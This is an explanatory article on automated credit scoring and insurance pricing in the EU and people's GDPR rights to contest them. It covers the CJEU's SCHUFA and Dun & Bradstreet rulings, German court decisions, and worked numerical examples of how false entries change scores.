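# Automated assessment of individuals by insurers and lenders, and the right to contest the data used in the EU

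## How insurers and lenders assess a person

Lenders and insurers in the European Union (EU) use software to assess applicants. A lender estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and an insurer estimates how much a customer will cost in claims. Both collect data about the person and feed it into a statistical model. The resulting number strongly influences whether the person gets the loan or policy, and at what price. For small standard products, such as a consumer loan of a few thousand euros, often no employee looks at the file.

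The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of information about identifiable people. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as how reliably they pay. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Every EU country has a data protection authority that enforces the regulation and handles complaints. Other laws on consumer credit, insurance and artificial intelligence (AI) also apply. A person's options after a bad result depend a great deal on where in the process the assessment went wrong.

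### The data and who holds them

A person who wants to borrow €3,000 and get a quote on car insurance first fills in an application form for each. The lender asks about income, rent, job and existing loans. The insurer asks about the car, the driver's age, the address and any past accidents. Each company keeps the answers. The form is the only source the applicant is certain to have seen, so mistakes in it are the easiest to spot.

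The lender then usually queries a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's debts and payments and sells reports and scores to lenders and other firms. Bureaus get data from the same firms that buy from them. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a Bavarian regional court's judgment on one woman's claim against a German bureau, describes how the bureau's business customers both report what people do and enquire about people they may want to deal with. A bill that one company reports as unpaid can therefore count against someone at a bank that knows nothing about the bill.

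The woman in that case had applied to several banks for ordinary loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000. All of them turned her down, often without giving a reason. The scores at issue were sent between December 2022 and October 2023. On a single day in July 2023, one company received four different scores for her, two banking scores and two mail-order scores.

Current-account records are a third source, held by the bank that runs the account. A bank lending to its own customer may already have years of salary payments, rent and returned direct debits on record. Another lender can see the records if the applicant lets a licensed service read the account. These data are more detailed than anything a bureau has, and they include a lot that nobody would think to put on a loan application.

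When a customer changes insurer, the new company can check the accident history on the form against a shared claims database, typically run by an industry body or a specialist company. Some insurers also set prices using mileage, speed and hard braking recorded by a box in the car, a phone app or the car itself. The insurer or its contractor usually holds the data from a box or app, while the carmaker holds the data sent by a connected car and may sell it, as General Motors did in the United States.

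Insurers and lenders also use address statistics, which are averages for a street or postcode rather than data about the applicant. They include how many residents default and how many cars are stolen. Data companies and credit bureaus compile them, and insurers can calculate them from their own claims. In lending, using neighbours' payment records to predict whether someone will pay is called geoscoring. The bureau in the Bayreuth case told the court that it does this only when it has no other information on a person, and that it had not done so for the claimant. Even by the bureau's own account, then, geoscoring affects the people it knows least about, such as someone who recently arrived in the country.

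### From the data to a credit score

A score is an estimate of the probability that a person will pay as agreed. The standard way to compute one is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. The law professor Katrin Blasek writes in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (2025) that SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, tells people it uses this method but has not told them which of their data it includes or how it weights them.

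The method works like this. The company takes records of past borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom didn't, and works out how strongly each recorded fact went together with repayment. Each fact gets a weight, positive or negative. For a new applicant the software adds up the weights that apply. The sum, z, is the log-odds of repayment: the natural logarithm of the chance that the person repays divided by the chance that the person doesn't. One formula turns it into a probability p:

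p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A single entry in a credit file can decide an application. In an invented example, a lender accepts applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 90%. One applicant's income, job and payment history add up to log-odds of 3.0, which is odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95.3%. If the bureau's file also contains an unpaid debt, and the model subtracts 1.2 for it, the log-odds fall to 1.8, the odds to about 6 to 1, and the probability to 85.8%. The lender then refuses her a loan it would otherwise have granted.

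If a debt recorded against a person belongs to someone else with the same name, the model produces the same result as if the debt were theirs, because it cannot check whether an entry is true.

Whether the mistake changes the decision depends on the rest of the file. The 90% cut-off corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2, so the applicant in the example started 0.8 above it and lost 1.2. Someone who starts at 4.0 and has the same false debt on record falls from 98.2% to 94.3%, still gets the loan, and may never find out that the entry exists. Errors do the most harm to people who were already fairly close to the cut-off.

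The percentage is easy to misread. According to the Bayreuth court, the bureau's basic score is more precisely the rate at which a group of people meet their obligations than the probability that one person in that group will do so. In the invented example, about 86 of every 100 people with the same sum repay. The lender refuses all 100 because it can't tell which 86 will repay, and the applicant can't prove in advance that she is one of them.

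Real scores have more parts than this. The Bayreuth bureau adjusts the basic score up or down depending on the inquiring company's industry and the kind of deal it is considering. Computers calculate the scores in bulk, with no human involvement. The public knew only generalities about the weights, for instance that reported defaults, insolvencies and frequent changes of address lower a score. Blasek gives one sample person's SCHUFA scores: a basic score of 99.62%, then 9,955 points for banks, 9,947 for cooperative banks, 9,988 for online and mail-order shops and 9,986 for physical shops. SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria for six such industry scores, and over 100 of them were in part hard to explain.

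To get away from this, SCHUFA planned in 2025 to introduce a single, simpler score with 12 criteria, which would leave out age and address and let people see their points for each criterion. Blasek welcomes the plan, but asks whether people will be able to understand why a criterion earns the points it does, or will only be told that the statistics came out that way. She says the change might lead from one black box into the next. Her concern seems fair. Seeing a weight of minus 1.2 is much better than not seeing it, but it doesn't explain why the weight isn't minus 0.6.

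The lender decides what follows from a score. It sets the cut-off, and it can also sort applicants into risk classes and charge the weaker ones more interest. How often bank staff review the result is disputed. The Bayreuth bureau said that its contracts forbid customers to process the score further by automated means, but the court was unconvinced. It thought that in largely automated mass business, it would be highly unusual for anyone to re-examine a refusal after a bad report from the bureau. It expected even a good report to be only one of several factors in major credit decisions. The judges heard the claimant but took no other evidence, so their view rests on their understanding of the trade rather than on data. Still, the bureau was in contact with the banks in question and offered no proof that they acted differently.

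### From the data to an insurance price

Insurers usually start from a base price for the type of policy and multiply it by a factor for each characteristic associated with higher or lower claims. A factor above 1 raises the price, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Credit models instead add up a value for each characteristic.

In another invented example, the base price of a car policy is €500 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 1.3 because the driver has an accident on record and by 1.1 because of the driver's postcode, so the price is €500 × 1.3 × 1.1 = €715. If the claims database has recorded somebody else's accident under the driver's name, the factor of 1.3 should not apply. The correct price is then €500 × 1.1 = €550, so the driver is paying €165 a year too much.

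Because the factors multiply, the same mistake costs more for people whose insurance is already expensive. With a base price of €1,000, say for a younger driver, the false accident adds €330 instead of €165. (Mathematically the two methods are close relatives, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.)

The bigger difference is that a customer is more likely to notice a refused loan than an inflated premium. The driver with the false accident on her record gets an offer but has no €550 quote to compare it with. She may decide that car insurance has become expensive and pay. An insurer can also refuse a customer outright, but an error in a price can go on for years without anyone complaining.

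### How much of this is AI

Neither of the calculations above needs AI as most people now understand the term. But banks and insurers are adopting it quickly, and the EU's supervisory bodies have published figures on this, which need careful interpretation.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, monitors how banks use AI. According to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks were deploying AI in September 2025, and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. A bank counts towards the 92% if it uses AI for any purpose on the EBA's list, which includes credit scoring and customer profiling but also fraud detection, writing code and preparing the minutes of meetings. The same document reports that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes,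 commonly to spot fraud and help call-centre staff.

By June 2026, banks were adopting AI faster and spending more on it, according to the EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), which named bias and poor data quality among the risks. More than 85% of the largest euro-area banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, use AI, according to a speech by ECB supervisor Pedro Machado summarised by the consultancy iason in its *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026).

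For credit scoring alone, the numbers look much smaller than 92%. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the ECB's supervisory arm, reports a strong increase between 2023 and 2024 in the number of AI uses at European banks, including credit scoring. The ECB (2025) also held workshops with 13 banks, 10 of which used AI to score credit. It put those 10 at about 67% of the large banks that had reported such uses, which implies a total of roughly fifteen. These are large banks, though, and together they assess a great many people.

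The most recent survey of insurers covers generative AI, which produces text and images. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EBA's counterpart for insurance, collected answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. In EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of them already used the technology, though most were still testing whether it works. Andres Lehtmets, who writes a newsletter on insurance regulation, reports from the same survey that the share was 65% and that 64% of the uses were in the back office. Some of that work affects individual customers. XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) lists support for underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and on what terms, alongside data extraction and document handling. The survey doesn't measure how many insurers set prices with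 AI, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how common that is.

It is also unclear which scoring systems count as AI. The ECB has proposed that logistic regression and similar credit scoring models should generally stay outside the "high-risk" class of the EU's AI Act, which brings extra duties, because the models are transparent and banks have used them for a long time (iason also summarises this opinion). SCHUFA's chief executive has said, as Blasek quotes her, that the company does not use complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. In 2025 there was still no official view on whether the AI Act covers SCHUFA's methods. A person can therefore be refused by a fully automatic system that appears in none of these statistics. The GDPR's rules on profiling and automated decisions apply whether the system uses a neural network or a weighted sum.

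### What a person can contest

In each invented example, the person could separately dispute the input data, the inference and the outcome. Input data are the recorded facts that go into an assessment, here the unpaid debt and the accident. An inference is a conclusion about the person drawn from the input data, such as the 85.8% or an insurer's risk class. The outcomes are the refusal and the price of €715.

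The data, the model's weighting and the lender's decision can each be wrong even when the other two are sound. The debt may belong to someone else. It may be real, but the model lowers the applicant's score far too much for a forgotten €40 bill. Or the debt and its weight may both be defensible, but the lender should still have listened when the applicant explained that she was in hospital when the bill came.

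Correcting the bureau's file and contesting the bank's decision have different effects. If the applicant gets the false debt removed from the file, every later score improves, whichever lender requests it. But the bank that turned her down last month doesn't automatically reopen her case. If she persuades that bank to reconsider but leaves the file uncorrected, she may get this loan, but the next lender will see 85.8% again. Often she will need to do both, and the firm that reported the debt, the bureau that stores it and computes the score, and the bank that refuses the loan can be three separate businesses, each with its own complaints department.

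In the Bayreuth case, both sides agreed that people could question the individual input data at the bureau and have them corrected or deleted. But the bureau had no procedure for contesting the calculation of the score, so people could not ask anyone for a review, give their side or challenge the result. The court held that the GDPR required such a procedure.

Inferences are the hardest of the three to contest, partly because it is unclear what would make one false. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier treated a score as an opinion, which is protected as free speech. The Bayreuth court disagreed, reasoning that computer programs don't have freedom of expression and that a score is an assertion of fact because the bureau itself presented its scores as the product of a scientifically sound method. This settles little, since the Bayreuth court is a regional court and the Federal Court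 of Justice is the country's highest civil court. Even if a score is an assertion of fact, the fact is about a group. A person could therefore refute a score of 85.8% by showing that an input was wrong or the model was flawed, but not by pointing to a spotless payment record. Finding a flaw in the model requires access to it.

The GDPR gives individuals six rights that matter here:

- Access (Article 15): a person can obtain the data a company holds on them, scores included, and an account of the logic behind an automated decision. This reaches input data, inference and outcome, but only to inspect them.
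- Rectification (Article 16): the company must correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. In practice this reaches the input data.
- Erasure (Article 17): the company must delete data that it no longer needs or had no right to process. This reaches input data and stored inferences.
- Restriction (Article 18): while a company checks data that a person disputes, it may store them but mostly not use them. This also reaches input data and stored inferences.
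- Objection (Article 21): a person can object, for reasons in their own situation, to processing that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds. This reaches the use of input data and the making of inferences.
- Protection from automated decisions (Article 22): a person can in principle refuse to be subject to an automated decision, and can have one reconsidered where the law permits it. This reaches the outcome.

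For this last right, an automated decision is one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Where the law allows such decisions, the safeguards include the right to contest the decision and human intervention, meaning review by someone with the authority and information to change the result.

The wording fits the loan in the example much less well than it fits a company that does everything itself, because the bureau makes the inference and the bank produces the outcome. According to Blasek, the bank used to give the applicant no information about the score because the score was the bureau's, and the bureau gave her only general information about its method because it said it had made no decision.

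## When a credit score counts as a decision: the SCHUFA case

The leading ruling on this split between bureau and bank is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

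SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The invented applicant above was refused with almost exactly the same score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its business customers, and that they made the actual decisions about contracts. Lenders generally have the score but not the calculation behind it.

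OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020 because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken Germany's rules on scoring. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, so her opponent in the case is Hesse, not SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In such a procedure, the Court of Justice explains what EU law means, and the national court applies the answer to the facts. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after OQ's complaint, and the Wiesbaden court still had to decide her case.

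SCHUFA argued that the Court of Justice should not answer the questions referred to it. It said that it had already erased the disputed score, and that a court could check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly. The Court rejected both arguments. When an authority rejects a complaint, national courts must be able to review that decision in full.

### The three conditions of Article 22

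Article 22(1) applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court concluded that a score like OQ's meets all three conditions.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It drew on recital 71, one of the non-binding explanations at the start of the regulation, under which a decision "may include a measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

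To decide whether the process was automated, the Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at what happened inside the bank. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produces the score from personal data and that this is profiling. A bank employee who reads the score afterwards doesn't change how it was produced. Angela Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024) that companies had believed a human step at the end kept them clear of Article 22. The judgment upset that common assumption. She also writes that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, but the judgment contains no such finding, and the result doesn't depend on one.

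The condition about effects was the difficult one, because a credit bureau doesn't itself refuse loans. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. A score with that consequence significantly affects the person. Calculating the score is therefore itself the decision when the score plays a determining role in the granting of credit.

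The Court heard no evidence about how German banks use scores. It based its premise that lenders rely strongly on them on the wording of the question and the Wiesbaden court's findings. Its ruling is therefore conditional. If a lender relies strongly on a score, the bureau makes an automated decision when it produces that score. German courts later discussed at length whether this condition was met.

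### The gap the Court wanted to close

The Court rejected the narrower reading, under which the score is only preparation and the bank's refusal is the only decision. Under that reading, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the logic behind OQ's score on the ground that it had made no decision. Even if the bank owed her an explanation, it would generally not have had the information to give one. Two companies that split the scoring and the lending decision between them would therefore have had fewer duties than one company that did both.

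The Court called this a gap in legal protection and a risk of circumvention, and closed the gap by placing obligations on the bureau. A bureau whose score has this effect must give people meaningful information about the logic involved, and it needs a legal ground and safeguards for making automated decisions. The Court left open whether the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, since the question before it was only about the score.

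Genicot welcomes the ruling and expects it to matter wherever one organisation makes a score or profile and another uses it. Credit bureaus also sell scores to landlords, employers and insurers. The ruling adds less for an insurer that computes its own risk class, because the same company makes both the inference and the decision.

### A ban with three exceptions

The Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, although its text describes a "right" not to be subject to them, and that a company can breach this prohibition even if the person affected never objects. This matters when a bank turns someone down without giving a reason, because that person doesn't know there is anything to object to.

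A company may make automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still offer the safeguards of Article 22(3), which include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a company relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards. The Court held that these must include the same minimum rights, as well as sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. Further limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

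None of the exceptions fits credit bureaus well. The contract exception is a poor fit because the applicant wants a contract with the bank and has none with the bureau. The text refers to a contract with "a data controller", which arguably covers the bank too, but the score would still have to be necessary for the loan. Genicot points out that Belgium and France have no consumer credit agencies of this kind, and banks there evidently still lend. Consent is also a weak basis because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and a person who needs a loan has little free choice if every bank wants a score from the same bureau.

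The remaining possibility is national law, and the only candidate the Wiesbaden court saw in Germany was paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It allowed scores to be used only if the data were demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and included more than addresses. An unpaid bill counted only in certain cases, such as when a court had confirmed the debt or the debtor had acknowledged it. Otherwise, the creditor usually had to send at least two written reminders and warn that a credit bureau might take the debt into account, and the debtor must not have disputed it. These conditions help protect against false entries, but the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that they were enough, because the paragraph regulated the use of scores and not how they were made. As quoted in the judgment, the paragraph also has no rules on human intervention, hearing the person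 or contesting a score, all of which the Court requires.

The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether paragraph 31 is compatible with EU law. If it is not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the ban. A national law could not make scoring lawful simply by declaring it so. It would have to respect the GDPR's general principles and could not fix in advance the balance between the interests of bureaus and individuals. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, a paper from the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), argues that the ruling permits scoring only within narrow limits, though the German legislature may allow it if it respects the GDPR. A later section covers Germany's new scoring statute.

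### How strong is "strongly"?

The ruling depends on the meaning of an adverb, *maßgeblich* in the German version. *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial*, a comment in the financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, cites two dictionary definitions, "decisive" and "to a considerable extent". These are different standards, because a factor can weigh considerably in a decision that would have been the same without it. The judgment's own wording also varies, referring to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, a score with a "determining role", and refusals in "almost all cases".

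The Court's reasoning is easiest to apply when a lender uses a fixed cut-off. If a bank refuses everyone whose bureau score is below 90%, a low score decides the outcome, even though a high score doesn't guarantee a loan because the bank also checks income. Genicot says many lenders work roughly like this, automatically refusing anyone below a threshold but not relying on the score alone for everyone else. Under the Court's reasoning, that should be enough for Article 22 to apply.

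Suppose instead that the bank has its own model, in which a bad bureau score is one input and takes 1.2 off the log-odds. The bank lends to anyone who reaches 2.2. An applicant whose other data add up to 3.0 drops to 1.8, and the bank refuses her a loan that she would otherwise have got. Somebody who starts at 4.0 drops to 2.8 and still gets the loan. Somebody who starts at 2.0 is refused with or without the bad score. Judged by its general practice, this bank probably does not draw strongly on the score, but the score determined the outcome for the applicant who started at 3.0.

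The Court's remark about "almost all cases" suggests looking at the bank's general practice, although its aim of protecting individuals favours looking at each refusal separately. A test of general practice is easier to administer, and one investigation could settle it for thousands of customers. A test of each refusal covers more of the people whom a score actually harmed, but each of them would first have to find out how the bank's model treated them.

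If the buyer's use of a score determines whether it counts as a decision, the same 85.96% can be a decision at one bank and only an opinion at another. This is also a problem for the bureau, which has to tell people about automated decisions in advance, before it knows how a buyer will use the score. Genicot raises the option of treating every score from a credit bureau as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which bureaus must disclose scores for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how a buyer later uses the scores.

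That would be simpler, and applicants would not have to argue about a bank's internal procedures. But it would go further than the Court did, because the Court's ruling depended on the lender drawing strongly on the score. Bureaus also have more control than the objection implies, since they choose their customers, write the contracts and could ask each bank whether it uses a cut-off.

### What contesting a score requires

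If a score is an automated decision, the person can contest it under Article 22(3). The article doesn't specify a deadline, a form or acceptable grounds for doing so. Legal scholars have tried to work out what the right must include to be effective.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, the law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right modelled on due process, the legal tradition of notice and a fair hearing. They distinguish four types of contestation system by whether the law sets detailed rules or only a general standard, and whether it guarantees just a procedure or substantive rights too. The text of Article 22(3) alone is close to a general standard, so a company can largely design its own review until an authority or a court objects.

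Emre Bayamlıoğlu (2018) argues in *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions* that, to be contestable, a system must be open to examination on its input data, the norms built into the inference and the decision rule, the context and consequences of the decision, and who is accountable. In OQ's case, these would be the entries she said were wrong, the weight of each entry and the bank's cut-off, the effect of losing the loan, and the company answerable for each step. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights. Bayamlıoğlu's later article, *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that the right to contest itself implies duties of transparency. This is persuasive, because people cannot dispute weights they have not seen.

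The reviewer must also be able to change the result. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) describes human intervention as a means for people to protect their rights, and calls for systems that make contesting possible by design. In a passage that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes, Almada writes that users and third parties must, at "a bare minimum", be able to seek human intervention effectively. The 2021 article also cites a survey by the researcher Sarah Myers West in which 245 social media users had chosen not to appeal. Some of them explained that they didn't know how or didn't expect an answer. Someone who needs a loan may be more persistent, but both reasons could easily apply to a bank's customers.

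*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends judging whether human involvement is real by looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An employee who may only confirm the computer's output fails on authority, and one who gets thirty seconds per file presumably fails on diligence.

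Finally, the person needs a reasoned reply. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting is more than human intervention or a general objection, and that it puts specific duties on the controller. If that is right, an employee can't just reopen the file and resend the same refusal. The employee has to address the applicant's argument, say whether the disputed entry was correct, and explain why the result stands or changes. Recital 71 supports this, since it mentions an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment.

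Neither company can do all of this alone. A bureau employee can check an entry, explain how much it counted, recalculate the score and send out a new one. Only the bank's loan officer can grant the loan, but she can't explain why the score was 85.96% rather than 93%. Even if OQ had convinced SCHUFA that 93% was right, the ruling would not have obliged the bank to reconsider her application. Circumstances outside the bureau's data are also better raised with the bank. An applicant can tell the bureau that she missed a bill because she was in hospital, but its model may not be able to use that fact, whereas a loan officer could take it into account.

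If several banks have turned an applicant down because of the same score, one successful review at the credit bureau helps the applicant more than arguing with each bank in turn, although the bureau does not review the banks' refusals.

### How German civil courts have applied the ruling

OQ went through a data protection authority and an administrative court. People can also sue a bureau directly in the civil courts, where the ruling has found little support. The Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) explained its reasons at length on 14 July 2025 in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). The claimant wanted the court to declare the automated scoring of him unlawful, stop the bureau from producing or sharing such scores, and award him damages. The three judges unanimously announced that they intended to reject his appeal as obviously hopeless, citing orders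 by two other panels of the same court from February 2025.

In the judges' view, Article 22 doesn't forbid scoring as such, since a score that stays inside the bureau affects nobody. They accepted that the Court of Justice had extended the ban from the company that decides to the company that makes the score, but only where the decision strongly depends on the score. National courts must check case by case whether the person deciding still has a real choice, or whether considerations other than the score influence the outcome.

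The judges doubted that most credit decisions meet the test. German law requires lenders to consider other factors besides a score, such as income, assets and security. The bureau had reported the claimant's score together with payment defaults that he didn't dispute, and a bank might well have refused him because of those defaults, whatever his score. The judges added that a bad report hardly ever stops a mail-order sale. The customer only has to pay in advance, and nobody has a right to buy on account.

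Above all, the claimant had not identified any specific refusal. He mentioned contracts he had been unable to conclude, but gave no date, company or subject for any of them. He had told the lower court that the rejections existed "digitally somewhere". The judges observed that he could have produced them or called as a witness the employee who handled his application.

It is hard to see how he could have won on those facts, because he asked for a general ban on automated scoring and the Court of Justice had tied its ruling to what lenders do with the score. The point about the defaults is also sound. If banks refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the reason may be the score itself or the unpaid debts behind it, which the bank can see for itself.

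Other parts of the order are weaker. Lenders' legal duty to consider income and assets doesn't prove that the score isn't decisive, because a bank can check an applicant's salary with care and still refuse everyone below a cut-off. The judges also suggested, following some legal commentators, that a bureau could avoid the problem by having its customers promise not to base decisions *exclusively* on a negative score. But the test in *OQ* is whether they draw *strongly* on it, and a bank could keep that promise by looking at one additional fact per application while still refusing almost everyone with a low score. The Bayreuth court, faced with a bureau that relied on clauses in its customer contracts, was not convinced that customers followed them in practice.

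The order also describes Article 22 as forbidding companies to subject someone to an automated decision against their will. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's statement that the ban applies without anyone having to invoke it.

The burden of proof may matter most in practice. OLG München expects the claimant to show that the score was decisive. It is fair to ask him to show which loan he applied for and when the bank refused it, because he knows both. But he doesn't know how the bank weighed the score, and the bank, which does, isn't a party to the case. Calling its loan officer as a witness helps only if one was involved, which is less likely the more the bank has automated its decisions.

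In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (29 September 2026), the legal scholar Ruth Janal argues that most German civil courts have responded to the Court of Justice's rulings on credit bureaus with "business as usual", keeping their earlier case law and merely supporting it with new arguments. She would have liked them to rethink their view of credit scoring, for example by looking at France, where private bureaus may not collect data on consumers. In her view, the courts are failing in their duty to make EU law effective. Her title, roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness", plays on the legal principle that imposes this duty.

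The Munich order only partly supports her argument. The judges could have dismissed this claim under any reading of *OQ*, because the man didn't identify a refusal. Their general doubts about whether scores matter to banks and their advice on contract clauses were unnecessary to the decision, and would make things harder for a claimant who has a dated rejection letter. The French comparison is less convincing as a criticism of the courts, because *OQ* doesn't require Germany to do without private bureaus.

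On 21 October 2026, three weeks after Janal's article, the Federal Court of Justice sent four SCHUFA cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer writes in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that the court accepted that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score can be sufficient proof.

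## What explanation is owed: Dun &amp; Bradstreet and the German rulings of 2026

The four people whose cases went back to Dresden wanted SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated their scores. The Court of Justice had dealt with the same demand about twenty months earlier, on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

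An Austrian court had already ruled for the customer, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It held in a final decision that the bureau had infringed the GDPR by giving the customer no meaningful information about the logic of the assessment and no sufficient reason for withholding it. When the customer tried to have that decision enforced, the court responsible for enforcement didn't know what the bureau had to send, so it asked the Court of Justice.

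The Austrian courts had already settled that the bureau owed the customer an explanation, so the answer concerns what an explanation must contain. It doesn't establish that losing a €10 phone contract always affects someone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

### What the bureau has to describe

Article 15(1)(h) GDPR lets people ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. "Meaningful" is vague enough that a credit bureau could take it to mean a paragraph about statistics on its website, while a claimant could take it to mean the source code.

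The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A general account of credit scoring is not enough because it doesn't cover the person's own data, and an algorithm on its own is not enough because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court of Justice added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

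The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, has pointed out that the Court didn't specify which items of information an explanation must contain. But the Court did say that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. This suggests a practical test: if a mistake in the file led to the refusal, the person should be able to find it using what the company sent.

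### Three ways to explain one refusal

The loan applicant in the invented example scored 85.8%, below the lender's cut-off of 90%, because of an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. She doesn't yet know the reason, and she asks the bureau to explain her score.

Suppose the bureau sends her its formula and a table of 250 weights, all correct. She could reproduce the 85.8% by hand, but only if the bureau also sends the values it entered for her, in the coded form the model uses. Even then she would have to notice that one variable with a cryptic name is 1 when it should be 0, and most people would give up before reaching it.

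Or the bureau sends a list of factors: payment history, current loans, length of credit history and recent applications. She can read it in ten seconds, but the same list applies to everyone in the bureau's database. She has always paid her bills, so she will probably assume her payment history helped her, and the list gives her no reason to think otherwise.

A third letter might state that the bureau has recorded an unpaid debt of €640, reported by a phone company in March, and that without this entry her score would have been 95.3%. She never owed a phone company €640, so this is the only one of the three explanations that lets her spot the mistake. She needs no mathematics to do so, and she knows which entry to dispute.

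That is a good argument for the kind of explanation the Court described only as possibly appropriate. But it holds only if the bureau tells her about the right change. She is about 0.4 short of the cut-off in log-odds. If €500 more in monthly income adds 0.4 in this model, the bureau could just as truthfully tell her that she would have reached 90% with a higher salary. She might then ask for a raise while the false debt stays in the file.

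It also works less well when a file contains two mistakes. If two false debts each lower her log-odds by 1.2, her log-odds fall to 0.6 and her score to 64.6%. Removing either debt only raises her score to 85.8%, and the lender still refuses. Software that looks for a single change that would have reversed the refusal would miss both debts.

The bureau could avoid both problems by listing every entry with the points it added or subtracted. This is easy for a weighted sum, because the score is calculated by adding up those points. It is harder when the effect of one entry depends on the others, for example if a debt counts for more when the person has recently moved. There is then no single correct number for how many points the debt took off her score. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose a convention for dividing up the effect, and different conventions can put different entries at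 the top of the list.

The bureau can't tell her that the debt isn't hers, however good its explanation is. She has to recognise that herself, so she needs to see the recorded facts as well as their weights. Other parts of Article 15 entitle her to a copy of her data and any available information about their source.

### When the company pleads secrecy

Companies often answer such requests by saying the weights are a trade secret, as SCHUFA told OQ. This argument used to succeed in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula and the weights as protected secrets in 2014, before the GDPR applied. Blasek mentions the ruling in her account of scoring as a black box.

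The worry behind the argument has some basis. A competitor learns very little from one person's explanation. But if a model is a plain sum of 250 weights and a starting value, and the bureau gives out exact scores and data, then 251 people with sufficiently different files could pool their letters and solve for every weight. A rival could then copy the model, and applicants could learn which entries to tidy up before applying. How much harm this would do depends on how much detail each letter contains.

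Under the Court of Justice's ruling in C-203/22, a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. It could, for instance, let a bureau keep 249 weights secret but require it to tell the applicant that one unpaid debt lowered her score by about ten percentage points.

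Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. An authority can't weigh a person's interests against a company's in an individual case if a statute has already decided in the company's favour.

The procedure puts the person at a disadvantage because she has to argue for the release of a document she can't read. It also takes an authority or a court to start it, and few people will go to one over a phone contract. The customer in Austria needed a final decision, a second court to enforce it and a judgment from the EU Court of Justice to get information that should have been in the first letter.

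### No decision, no explanation

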